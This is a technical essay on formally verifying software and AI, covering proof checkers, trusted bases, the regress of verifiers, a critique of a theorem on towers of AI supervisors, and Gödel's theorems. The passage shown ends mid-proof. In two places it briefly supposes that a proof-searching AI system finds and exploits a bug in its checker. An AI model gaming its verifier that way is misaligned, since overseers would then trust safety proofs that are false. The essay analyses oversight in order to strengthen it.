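# Can a verifier be verified? Gödel's theorems, the regress of verifiers and proofs of AI safety

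## How a machine checks a proof

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system has a stated property, for instance that a program never writes outside its own memory. People write the proof in an exact language, and another program checks it. Hales (2013), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine*, lists chips, compilers, operating-system kernels and aircraft guidance among the things engineers verify with such tools. Some researchers want to do the same for AI systems. A proof can cover every possible case, while testing covers only the cases somebody tried.

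However, the checker is also a program and can have bugs. Another program could verify the checker, but that program would need verifying too, and it is not obvious where this stops. The logician Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, raise a separate problem because they limit what a system of axioms can prove, including its own consistency. Some authors conclude that nobody can verify an AI system at all. Judging that conclusion requires some knowledge of the surprisingly few things a checker does.

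### A proof in three lines

A checker works inside a formal system, which consists of a precise language, a set of axioms (statements that need no proof) and some inference rules (permitted steps from old statements to new ones). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* adds the condition that a mechanical procedure must be able to determine whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, has infinitely many axioms, but a program can recognise any one of them because they follow a few fixed patterns.

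A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. Suppose a toy system has two axioms, "A" and "A implies B", and one rule, modus ponens, which lets us infer Y from X and "X implies Y". Here is a proof of B, with the checker's work beside it.

| Line | Statement | Reason given | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | axiom | Looks for "A" in the list of axioms, finds it, accepts the line |
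| 2 | A implies B | axiom | Looks for "A implies B" in the list, finds it, accepts the line |
| 3 | B | modus ponens, lines 1 and 2 | Confirms that line 2 has the form "X implies Y", that X matches line 1 and that Y matches line 3, then accepts the line |

If line 2 were "B implies A" instead, the checker would find no such axiom and reject the proof. Adding "B implies A" to the axioms would make line 2 pass, but line 3 would fail, because the part of line 2 before "implies" is B and line 1 is A. B is still a theorem, since the original three lines still prove it. A rejection therefore means only that this particular text is not a proof, and the statement may still be true and provable.

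The checker did not use the meanings of A and B. Let A stand for "the valve is shut" and B for "the tank cannot overflow". If somebody has left the valve open, the axiom A is false. The checker will still correctly accept the same three lines, but the tank may overflow. Logicians call a checker sound if it accepts only real proofs, and a formal system sound if what it proves is true.

Consistency is a weaker requirement. A formal system is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Adding "not A" to the toy system as a third axiom would make it inconsistent. Ordinary logic has more rules than modus ponens, and they allow any statement to be proved from a contradiction. From A one may infer "A or C", for any C, and from "A or C" together with "not A" one may infer C. An inconsistent system with these rules therefore proves every statement, and a checker will accept all the proofs. Lean, a widely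 used piece of proof software, lets users add axioms, and its manual warns that the software cannot check whether the additions are consistent. A consistent system can also prove false statements. The axiom about the valve contradicts nothing in the toy system, but it can still be wrong about the valve.

### Checking a proof and finding one

Checking a given proof always ends in a yes or no, because the proof has finitely many lines and each line takes finitely many steps to check. This holds even if the author doesn't say how each line was derived. Line 1,000, for example, has 999 lines before it, so to check whether it follows by modus ponens, a program has to try at most 999 × 999 ordered pairs of earlier lines, just under a million.

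Checking a proof may take a while. Steps in real proof software take more computation than those in the toy system because the checker often has to calculate whether two expressions are equal, and even a short proof can require a very long calculation. A user can stop the check, but the proof is then not accepted, so slowness by itself never lets a false theorem through.

Finding a proof is a different kind of problem from checking one. In principle, a program can generate every possible text in the language, shortest first, and run the checker on each. The search eventually finds a proof if one exists. Otherwise it runs forever, and somebody watching it has no general way to tell whether it will end. Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether the statement is a theorem,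 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The same is true of any consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. A program can decide every statement in some weaker theories, such as the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication.

Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, met this difference between finding and checking a proof on a large scale. They took 4,694 simple algebraic laws and asked, for every ordered pair, whether the first implies the second, which makes 22,028,942 questions. No program can answer every question of this type, but a computer search through small multiplication tables settled well over half of them. The hardest single case took the participants several months to settle and write up, in just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Checking those lines requires none of the ingenuity that went into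 finding them.

This helps with safety claims, up to a point. Whoever wants to use a program can supply a proof that it is safe, and the program stays off if they can't find one. Nobody has to build a machine that decides whether an arbitrary program is safe. Undecidability makes a proof harder to find, and may make finding one impossible, but it doesn't affect checking one.

### Proof assistants

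Writing out a serious proof in steps as small as modus ponens would be impractical, so people use a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Examples include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. The user writes in a fairly comfortable language and can use automated tools to fill in the tedious parts. The proof assistant translates the result into small steps in a much simpler language, and a small part of the software, called the kernel, checks them.

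Most of a proof assistant can be buggy without harming the result. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026), in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, explain that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel will reject it. The kernel itself has to be correct, so designers keep it small.

The author of a proof, like buggy automation, does not need to be trusted. AI systems now write many formal proofs. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Proof Assistants in the Age of AI* that language models can produce thousands of lines of verified mathematics with minimal human guidance. The weblog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI used Lean to fully formalize its results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) states that trust in such proofs rests on the kernel and the statement, never on the model that wrote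 the proof.

### What "proved safe" depends on

Suppose a company announces a machine-checked proof that its program is safe. Many things besides the proof have to be right before anyone can rely on the program. Together, these are called the trusted base, an idea that John Rushby brought into computer security in 1981, according to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software. They are listed below from the top down.

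1. The specification, which is the formal statement that the proof establishes. Somebody has to turn "safe" into symbols and may do it badly. A sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the specification "the output is in ascending order". Avigad and colleagues give the example of a library whose "mul" is not really multiplication: a flawless proof that mul x y = mul y x would then not show that multiplication is commutative.

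2. The model of the program. A proof concerns a mathematical description of the program, and the description can differ from the real thing. Avigad and colleagues were verifying part of a system that certifies computations for blockchains. They translated the relevant code into Lean and proved their theorem about the translation. They left out some of the surrounding machinery, and the assumption that it works appears among the theorem's hypotheses.

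3. The logic, meaning the axioms and rules themselves. If they are inconsistent, every specification has a proof. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) calls this layer the "trusted theory base" and separates it from the "trusted code base", the software that implements it. The split is useful, because perfect code can implement a bad logic.

4. The checker, which in a proof assistant is the kernel. A fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement is a soundness bug, and the usual demonstration of one is an accepted proof of a contradiction, which Lean users call a proof of False. Bolan and colleagues describe such bugs as rare but not unknown.

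5. The compiler, which translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. It can introduce an error that was not in the source.

6. The operating system, which loads the files, hands out the memory and passes on the result.

7. The hardware, down to single bits of memory.

More computing does not help with a wrong specification, the top layer of the stack, because it can only be checked against what people had in mind. Lean's reference manual says the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the intended statement. Bolan and colleagues write that only human review guards against mistakes in the specification. An AI system that writes the proof may well write the statement too, but somebody still has to read the statement.

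A proof about a program depends on a compiler, an operating system and hardware when a computer checks it, and the program depends on them again when a computer, perhaps a different one, runs it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's kernel, makes the same distinction between trusting a proof about a program and trusting the compiled program. A fault during checking can let a bad proof through, and the remedy is to check the proof again on other equipment. Rechecking will not reveal a fault in the system that runs the program, which can make the program unsafe even though the proof is correct.

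Hardware faults can corrupt a long calculation. Cosmic rays set off showers of neutrons that can flip a bit in a memory chip, and Hales estimated how many such errors to expect in a famous algebra calculation that used 64 gigabytes of memory for 77 hours. He took a typical rate of 1,000 errors per billion hours for each megabit. Since 64 gigabytes is 512,000 megabits, the expected number of errors is 10⁻⁶ × 512,000 × 77, or about 39. Mathematicians have since repeated the calculation about five times with identical results, which suggests that the result is not due to hardware faults, because random errors are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer every time. Repeating the calculation does not help detect a bug in the code, because the bug would affect every run in the same way.

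Large programs do not automatically belong to the trusted base. *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020) identifies which components behind one machine-checked theorem a reader has to trust. These include the hardware, the operating system and Isabelle's proof checking. The reader does not have to trust the program that carried out the difficult search, because it produced a record that a simpler program could check. Nor does the reader have to trust the simpler program, because Isabelle had checked a proof of its correctness.

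In the Equational Theories Project, Lean checked 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, and ordinary programs outside Lean derived the rest of the 22 million answers from these. The derivation is simple (if P implies Q and Q implies R, then P implies R), and a bug in it seems unlikely, but anyone who relies on the full set of answers relies on those programs as well as on the kernel.

With enough work, a team can reduce the number of layers that must be trusted. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel (the core of an operating system, unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel) with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. The proof in Klein (2009) assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were all correct. The project has since extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs. According to seL4's *What the Proofs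 Assume*, users of this version no longer need to trust the compiler or the linker (the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program). Faults may remain in the handwritten assembly, boot code and cache handling, where the project relies on people reading the code thoroughly.

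## The argument that every verifier needs another verifier

A checking program can have a bug, and people who read seL4's assembly code line by line can miss one. A second team of readers can miss the same bug. Philosophers call it a regress when every checker needs another checker. Critics of formal verification have used this regress as an argument for decades, first against verifying ordinary software and more recently against verifying AI.

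### From blind faith to an endless chain

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), the most famous early attack on program verification, barely mentions the regress of verifiers. It argues that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, put it in their own words, generalised it and used it elsewhere, not because somebody has checked a long chain of formal steps. Even this process can miss an error for years. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture (that four colours are enough for any flat map) stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists announced contradictory results about the same object. They exchanged proofs, and neither group could find the other's mistake. A third group then produced a proof that supported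 the Americans, which made their result more likely but did not quite settle the matter, and the Japanese group went back to think.

De Millo and colleagues thought that a proof of a program's correctness would never get this treatment, because it is long and dull and nobody will read it. They imagined a programmer who feeds 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and comes back hours later to find a 20,000-line verification and the message "VERIFIED". Believing that message without any real-world basis for trusting the machine would be blind faith. They mentioned the possible failure of the verifier itself in only one clause, where they asked the reader to suppose that it hadn't failed. They were more bothered that, even with a correct proof, the programmer would still not know how reliable or safe the program is.

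In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that a verifier would never report "VERIFIED" for a real-life program, but seL4 is one and has been verified. They also held that a verification is worthless unless people can read and understand it, but a proof assistant's kernel can check every line without a person reading it. They were right that no proof can cover the step from what people want to a formal specification. Lamport, in a note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), says they made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. In his view, they contrasted sensible engineers who ignored verification with its most naive advocates, of whom there were unfortunately quite a few.

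The philosopher James Fetzer brought the regress into the debate in 1988, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea*. According to *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025), his main argument was that a program sits in the memory of a physical computer, so a proof about the program in the abstract cannot guarantee what the machine will do. Fetzer had no special objection to proofs about abstract machines, but once a proof is about a real machine, somebody has to find out how reliable the verifying programs are. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) quotes the passage in which Fetzer asked "How do we verify the verifiers?" and answered that the question invites a regress.

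Paulson, who wrote the first version of the proof assistant Isabelle, replies that this argument works only against somebody who thinks verification makes all testing unnecessary. The seL4 developers still test the code their proof assumes is correct, the configurations it does not cover, the kernel's speed, and whether the interface they specified is the one they intended. Physicists also prove theorems about mathematical models, and nobody dismisses their results because planets are not mathematical objects. Fetzer may not have disagreed with much of this, since he protested in a later online exchange that he had always accepted that program verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics.

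McCarthy (1989), a founder of AI research and one of Fetzer's opponents, also chose the description "applied mathematics". His draft *The Very Idea of Program Verification* gives the example of a program that clears aircraft to land. One specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs, for instance by requiring that it clear an aircraft only after the one ahead has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Another specification is that the aircraft land safely. That depends on sensors, radios and pilots obeying instructions, so it becomes a mathematical question only within a theory of how they behave. The theory may be wrong, but engineers who build bridges also rely on theories that may be wrong.

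Three later works, all quoted by Yampolskiy, state the regress more generally. In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie asked whether a really strict notion of proof would not also require formal verification of the theorem-proving software, and recalled the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards. *Passages of Proof* (2003), by Cristian Calude, Elena Calude and Solomon Marcus, included human checkers. If an agent who checks a proof can err, another agent has to check the first, and so on until nobody is left, and in principle all of them could have made a mistake. The chain is finite, so nobody has checked the last agent. In 2009, Cristian Calude and Christine Müller went further and wrote that the formal prover itself cannot be proved correct. Taken literally, this is false, since several teams have proved proof checkers correct, but those proofs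 also needed something to check them.

### Yampolskiy's argument, step by step

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, developed these remarks into a general thesis that he calls unverifiability, and published a journal version in 2017. He defines a verifier as any agent that can check a proof step by step, including people, programs, the mathematical community and hypothetical superintelligences. He considers unverifiability a more general result than Gödel's incompleteness theorems. His argument, in numbered steps, is roughly as follows.

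1. Trust in a formal proof can be no stronger than trust in the verifier that checked it.
2. Every verifier can make mistakes, so every verifier needs a verifier of its own.
3. The new verifier can make mistakes as well, so the chain has no end. In practice it usually stops at a single human being, and nobody can verify how a human mind works.
4. Checking therefore never gives a 100% guarantee. More checking only raises the probability that the proof is correct.
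5. Verifying software is a special case of checking proofs, so the same limit applies to software.
6. An AI system can itself serve as a verifier, and nobody can verify a verifier.
7. AI is therefore unverifiable, and so potentially unsafe.

AI systems are software, so if the fifth step is right, the argument already covers them and the sixth step adds nothing. If the sixth step has to support the conclusion alone, it proves far too much. A pocket calculator can verify sums, so the same reasoning would imply that nobody can verify anything about pocket calculators. The step confuses a system's reliability as a verifier with its other properties. Perhaps nobody can establish that a given AI system is an infallible judge of proofs, but somebody may still be able to prove that it never sends the command to open a certain valve. That proof would hold even if the system judged proofs very badly.

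How much the whole argument shows depends on what "unverifiable" means. The word can mean at least three things: that nobody can be absolutely certain an AI system is safe, that nobody can have strong assurance that it is safe, or that no proof of its safety can exist.

The premises support the conclusion about absolute certainty. If every verifier has some chance of error, and only other verifiers can check it, then the chance of error never reaches zero. The same is true of the multiplication table, every textbook theorem, and the argument itself. Yampolskiy admits this about his own argument in his acknowledgements, where he writes that it is not guaranteed to be correct "but probably is". He evidently thinks a probably correct argument is worth publishing and acting on, and by the same reasoning a probably correct proof that a reactor controller shuts the right valve would be worth having.

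Concluding "no strong assurance" from there would require a premise about how often verifiers go wrong, and the seven steps contain none. Elsewhere, the paper cites an estimate that at least a third of mathematical publications contain errors, and figures for software that range from 2.3 to about fifty bugs per thousand lines. At the lower rate, a proof checker of 10,000 lines would have 23 bugs. But these rates are for ordinary papers and ordinary software, and most bugs in a checker would make it crash, run slowly or reject a good proof without affecting its soundness. A regress argument cannot supply the rate of soundness bugs, which has to be found by examining actual checkers.

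Yampolskiy does not rule out strong assurance. He concludes that probabilistic verification, which examines more and more parts of a proof so that the probability that it is correct keeps rising, should be capable of giving "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If anything, he concedes too much, because repeating a check guards against random hardware faults but not against a bug in the checker. Greater assurance therefore also requires checks that fail in different ways.

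The claim that no safety proof can exist confuses having a proof with being certain that one has it. The three-line proof of B from "A" and "A implies B" was a proof before any program checked it, and it would remain one even if every checker had bugs. The regress concerns how people come to know that a text is a proof, and has no bearing on whether such a text exists.

So the regress argument needs a further premise to condemn AI. Yampolskiy (2020) supplies one in *On Controllability of AI*, where he concludes that people can at best build safer AI, never 100% safe AI, and that this is not enough when the survival of humanity is at stake. With existential impacts, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Anyone who accepts this will find the lack of absolute certainty decisive.

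The premise has some merit, because small risks add up when people take them repeatedly. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year has about a 63% chance of happening within a thousand years. But this is a reason to demand a very small probability, not to treat all probabilities above zero alike. At 1 in a billion each year, the chance over the same thousand years is about 1 in a million. A standard of zero risk would also rule out every alternative to building AI, since none of them is certain to be safe.

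Yampolskiy doesn't always apply the strict standard. In the 2020 paper he says that people can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program at the source code level, and that such a program is in every sense controllable and safe. Under his 2016 argument, nobody could verify even that program, because the person or program that read the source code might have made a mistake. In the 2020 paper he is using "verify" in the ordinary sense, in which a careful check of a small program counts. In that sense, tic-tac-toe differs from superintelligence in the size and openness of the system, which the regress argument doesn't address.

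Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* has the same gap. She defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets its safety requirements in every possible scenario. She argues that no containment can be foolproof because verification of a general AI can only ever be probabilistic. That argument is about absolute certainty, and Haider still recommends formal verification as an imperfect approximation that helps to manage risk. Her advice is sensible, but it assumes that the regress leaves room for useful amounts of assurance.

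### Letting the chain stop

The regress of verifiers is a special case of an ancient problem about knowledge. A belief needs a reason, that reason needs another, and the chain seems to have no end. The traditional reply is that the chain may stop at something people accept without further proof.

McCarthy gave this kind of reply in 1989, when he explicitly raised the question of an infinite regress of verifiers. His first answer was that a verifier is a single program, so if many people are going to rely on it, it is worth putting a great deal of human work into checking it. If a thousand verified systems all depend on one checker, a year spent reading the checker's code amounts to less than nine hours per system. It would be impractical to read a thousand separate proofs with that much care.

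McCarthy's other answer was to run the verifier on a proof of its own correctness. He granted that this is not conclusive in principle, but he thought real bugs were unlikely to make a verifier wrongly accept that proof. Yampolskiy objects that a verifier could contain exactly such a bug. They can both be right. As McCarthy suggests, there is no particular reason for an accidental bug to affect the one proof that would reveal it, so the self-check is decent evidence. His reasoning is weaker when somebody plants the bug on purpose, or when an AI system that searches for proofs happens to find a bug and benefits from it. He had little reason to worry about either in 1989.

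A checker can be correct without being verified. If a kernel has no soundness bugs, everything it accepts is a real proof, even if nobody has ever looked at its code. Another verifier gives people a reason to believe that the kernel is correct. They can also have other good reasons, such as having read the code or having watched thousands of users fail to break it. None of these reasons is perfect, but De Millo and colleagues pointed out in 1979 that engineers have a mature idea of what "reliable" means, and that it never means "perfect". Although they were arguing against program verification, their point is also a good answer to anybody who rejects a verification because its checker might be wrong.

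A sceptic can object that if people may stop at an unproved kernel, they may as well stop sooner and take the developer's word that the AI is safe. The answer has to be that some stopping places are better than others. A program of a few thousand lines that many people have read and tried to break is a better place to stop than a system of a hundred billion numerical weights whose workings nobody understands, or the word of a company with something to sell. This complicates the case for stopping, because somebody must explain for each chain of verifiers why its stopping place is a good one.

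### What happens if the chain never stops

Many people assume that an endless chain of verifiers would leave the proof at the bottom with no support, and a simple calculation seems to support this. Suppose each level has a 0.99 probability of being right if the next one is right, and is certainly wrong otherwise. With a perfect verifier at the top, the proof at the bottom of a 100-level chain has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, of being right. With 1,000 levels the probability is about 0.00004, and for an endless chain it is zero. David Hume argued similarly in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that doubts about one's own judgement, and doubts about those doubts, would eventually extinguish all belief.

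The philosophers David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg, in *Fading Foundations* (2017), showed that zero is a special case, which comes from assuming that a level is certainly wrong when the next one is wrong. This assumption doesn't hold for verifiers, because a checker with a bug still gives the right verdict on most proofs.

So let a level be right with probability 0.99 when the next one is right, and with probability 0.04 when the next one is wrong. Write q for the probability that the next level is right. The probability p for the level below it is then

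p = 0.99 × q + 0.04 × (1 − q) = 0.04 + 0.95 × q.

If every level of an endless chain has the same prospects, p and q must be equal. This gives p = 0.04 + 0.95 × p, so 0.05 × p = 0.04 and p = 0.8. The equation therefore determines p even though the chain has no top level.

The table uses finite chains to show why. For each chain length, it gives the probability that the bottom level is right when the top level is certainly right and when it is certainly wrong.

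| Steps from the top to the bottom | Top level certainly right | Top level certainly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.971 | 0.114 |
| 10 | 0.920 | 0.321 |
| 50 | 0.815 | 0.738 |
| 100 | 0.801 | 0.795 |

Each step multiplies the influence of the final verifier by 0.95. After a hundred steps it hardly matters whether that verifier was perfect or useless, and in the limit the result depends only on the two conditional probabilities, 0.99 and 0.04, which hold at every step.

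This is a good philosophical answer to the claim that an endless chain of fallible support must be worthless, but it is a poor model of proof checking, because actual chains are short. A program, a kernel and a proof about the kernel make three or four levels. In the table, the top level still determines after three steps whether the value is 0.971 or 0.114, so engineers with a chain of that length should worry about where it stops.

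The 0.04 is also made up. If a faulty checker with one obscure bug still gives the right verdict nine times out of ten, the number should be 0.9, and the chain settles at 0.9/0.91, or about 0.989. Nobody has measured this number for real checkers, and it would depend on who wrote the proofs. It would be high for proofs by honest mathematicians and could be close to zero for proofs by an AI system that has learned to look for the bug.

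Worse, the model assumes that the same two probabilities hold all the way up and that each level depends only on the next. Real levels share things, which may include the type of processor they run on, the logic they rest on and the small group of programmers who wrote them. An inconsistency in a shared logic would undermine every level at once, however many there are, and the formula doesn't account for that. So the calculation shows only that an endless chain does not by itself imply a probability of zero, and 0.8 shouldn't be taken as an estimate of anything about Lean or seL4.

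### A theorem about towers of AI supervisors

The verifiers may themselves be AI systems. Researchers working on scalable oversight have proposed several ways for AI systems to help people oversee more capable ones, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) offers a proof that adding more AI supervisors can never produce a certified guarantee of safety.

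The proof rests on Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953. According to the theorem, if a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

For example, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually print "shut". If one could, it could also tell whether any program M ever finishes. We could write a new program that runs M, discards its output, and prints "shut" once M has finished. The new program would print "shut" if M finishes and not otherwise, so checking it for "shut" would reveal whether M finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell this for every program.

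Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. The definitions are these.

- A safety property P is a set of functions. A program is safe if the function it computes belongs to P.
- A self-modification step, written Φ, is a computable rule that turns any program into a successor program. What the successor computes may depend only on what the old program computed, and not on how somebody wrote it.
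- Φ is disruptive if it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. In addition, a program that computes nothing has to count as unsafe and to stay unsafe after the step.
- A supervisory tower is a sequence of systems M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. M₀ is the AI that people want to control, and each later system has the task of verifying P for the one before it.

The paper first shows that for a disruptive Φ, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the step leaves its safety status unchanged. Rice's theorem applies because keeping the same status is a property of what a program computes, and the program that computes nothing has this property while the safe program that becomes unsafe lacks it.

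The theorem about towers follows from applying the earlier result to the supervisors. Assume that every supervisor is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation, and modifies itself by a disruptive step. Then no finite tower yields an algorithmically certified guarantee that M₀ will stay safe, and an infinite tower has no level at which certification becomes decidable. This is because no algorithm can certify in advance that M₁ will still be a correct supervisor after it rewrites itself. Adding M₂ to watch M₁ creates the same problem for M₂, and the top system in any finite tower has no supervisor.

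Many safety properties are prohibitions, such as never opening the valve. The theorem as stated does not cover these, because a program that computes nothing obeys all of them. It can easily be extended to them, since Rice's theorem only requires that the step preserve the status of some programs and change that of others. The proof also uses P, the safety property of the supervised system, where it should use the property of being a correct supervisor. Using the right property would fix this, provided the supervisor's self-modification can disrupt that property.

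With these repairs, the theorem shows that nobody can build a universal supervisor that takes any self-modifying AI and always predicts correctly whether its next version will be safe. Whether the theorem applies to the supervisors people would actually build depends on its assumptions, three of which a builder can avoid.

The paper assumes that each supervisor modifies itself. It argues that an adequate supervisor must be Turing-complete and then treats self-modification as a consequence, but a Turing-complete system need not modify itself. The interpreter for an ordinary programming language can run any program without rewriting itself. A company can freeze a supervisor, check it once and refuse all updates. The theorem then does not apply to that level of the tower, since Gumbau Mezquita agrees that the problem of lasting safety disappears for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

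The claim that a supervisor must be as expressive as the system it audits comes from a model in which a weaker verifier sees only how the system behaves on a limited set of inputs. Such a verifier misses the fault when a system behaves well on those inputs and badly on another. The model describes testing fairly, but it leaves out verifiers that read the code. For example, a short proof can show that a one-line program returns 0 for all of its infinitely many possible inputs.

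A checker that receives a proof along with a program can therefore be much simpler than the program. The paper itself discusses such an arrangement, proof-carrying code, in which the AI must attach a safety proof before it may act. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the verifier then remains fast. However, the AI cannot take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. That may be a serious limitation, but it is a different problem from having an AI that nobody can check.

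The most important assumption is that certification must come from a general decision procedure, one that works for every program. Rice's theorem and the results derived from it concern such procedures and do not imply that any particular program is impossible to prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita overlooks this when he concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

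A small example that meets all the conditions on Φ shows the mistake. Suppose programs take and return whole numbers, and call a program safe if it returns 0 on input 0. In the self-modification step, the successor returns the old program's answer for input 1 when given 0 or 1. On every other input, it returns the old answer plus 1. This step is disruptive, because a program that returns 0 on input 0 and 5 on input 1 goes from safe to unsafe, while a program that never returns anything stays as it is. So no algorithm can tell for every program whether the step preserves its status.

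If the starting program returns 0 on every input, then after t steps it returns 0 on inputs 0 and 1, and t on all others. It never stops changing, but it is safe at every stage. The proof takes two lines. The program returns 0 on inputs 0 and 1 at the start, and if it does so at one stage, it does so at the next. A checker can confirm this proof without solving the general problem.

The example is tiny, and nobody knows how to write such a proof for a large AI system that rewrites itself in ways its designers did not foresee. This practical difficulty would be just as serious if Rice's theorem were false, because even a decidable question can be too hard to answer.

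The paper allows far more verification of a single fixed system than its title suggests. Gumbau Mezquita states that the safety of one specific finite structure is decidable, since a program can search through all its states, and that even a general AI can therefore be verified at a single instant. Whether a property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations remains undecidable. Here he relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can even list all the statements of first-order logic that hold in every finite structure.

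Even searching one structure may be impractical. The paper shows that in the worst case the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and no time limit. No fast method is known for the hardest of these problems. One gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits, which is too many for any computer to check one by one. A proof can sometimes cover all of them at once by showing that no permitted step leads from a good state to a bad one.

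Gumbau Mezquita presents the tower theorem as the formal counterpart of Yampolskiy's regress, but the two describe largely separate problems, and an engineer could solve either one and still face the other. The regress arises because any checker may make a mistake, even on a question as simple as whether 7 × 8 is 56. The theorem is about the range of questions that one algorithm can answer, and it would hold even for supervisors that never made mistakes.

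The paper also states that first-order logic is too weak to describe the whole numbers uniquely and does not contain Peano arithmetic. The first claim is true, because first-order axioms always allow unintended interpretations with extra "numbers" beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. But the second is mistaken. Peano arithmetic, as logicians normally use the term, is a first-order theory, and a program can check proofs from its axioms. The paper therefore offers designers a false choice between a logic that is too weak for arithmetic and second-order logic, which has no complete set of proof rules. The mistake does not affect the tower theorem, which rests on Rice's theorem. The paper is also right that Peano arithmetic is incomplete, which means that some true statements about numbers have no proof in it.

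## What Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply for a verifier

Peano arithmetic cannot prove some true statements about numbers, so anyone who wants to prove an AI system safe has to worry that "this system is safe" is one of them. Gödel's theorems do not list all of these statements, but their proofs construct examples that give a good idea of which safety claims are at risk.

### The first theorem

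Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system T that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. For every such system, there is a statement for which T can prove neither the statement nor its negation. Paulson (2021), in *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle*, adds that the statement is true.

The theorem fails without these conditions. Alfred Tarski's formalisation of plane geometry contains too little arithmetic, and an algorithm can settle every question in it, although Paulson (2021) notes in *Do Gödel's incompleteness theorems matter?* that the algorithm is extremely slow. An inconsistent system has no gaps because it proves every statement. A system whose axioms were all the true statements of arithmetic would have no gaps either, but nobody could build a checker for it because no program could recognise its axioms.

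Gödel's proof turns claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Any text corresponds to a number, just as a computer file is one long binary number. Checking a proof is a calculation, so "text number p is a proof of statement number s" is a claim about two numbers. For any particular p and s, T contains enough arithmetic to carry out the calculation and prove the right answer. Prov(A) stands for the claim that some number p is the number of a proof of A in T.

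The next step is to build a statement that is equivalent to its own unprovability. Let F(x) be the following formula:

*Putting the number x in place of the variable in formula number x gives a statement that has no proof in T.*

This formula has a number too, say k. Replacing x with k gives F(k), the claim that there is no proof of the statement we get by putting k into formula number k. Formula number k is F(x), so that statement is F(k) itself. Logicians call F(k) a diagonal sentence, and we will call it G. T can prove that G is equivalent to the negation of Prov(G).

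Suppose T proves G. That proof has some number p, and T can confirm this by calculation, so T proves Prov(G). But T also proves that G is equivalent to not-Prov(G), so it proves not-Prov(G) and is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore has no proof of G, which is what G states, so G is true.

Showing that T cannot disprove G is slightly harder. If T disproved G, it would prove that G has a proof when there is none. That theorem would be false, but T could still be consistent, so Gödel ruled this out by assuming something stronger than consistency. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser needed only consistency because he used a different sentence, roughly "for every proof of this sentence there is a smaller-numbered proof of its negation". Popescu and Traytel, in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, used Isabelle to compare the assumptions behind several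 such variants.

### The second theorem

Let Con(T) be the statement that no number is the number of a T-proof of 0 = 1. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent T with somewhat more arithmetic cannot prove Con(T). The usual proof needs T to satisfy three derivability conditions, which Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, states for any statements A and B:

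- D1: If T proves A, then T proves Prov(A). An actual proof of A is a particular number, and T can check it by calculation.
- D2: T proves that if Prov(A implies B) and Prov(A), then Prov(B). In other words, T can prove that modus ponens combines two proofs into a third.
- D3: T proves that if Prov(A), then Prov(Prov(A)). This is D1 again, except that T itself now has to prove it.

From these, the theorem takes five lines.

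| Line | What T proves | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prov(G) implies Prov(Prov(G)) | D3 |
| 2 | Prov(G) implies Prov(not-Prov(G)) | T proves that G implies not-Prov(G). By D1, T proves that this implication has a proof, and D2 does the rest |
| 3 | Prov(G) implies Prov(0 = 1) | Proofs of Prov(G) and of not-Prov(G) combine into a proof of 0 = 1 |
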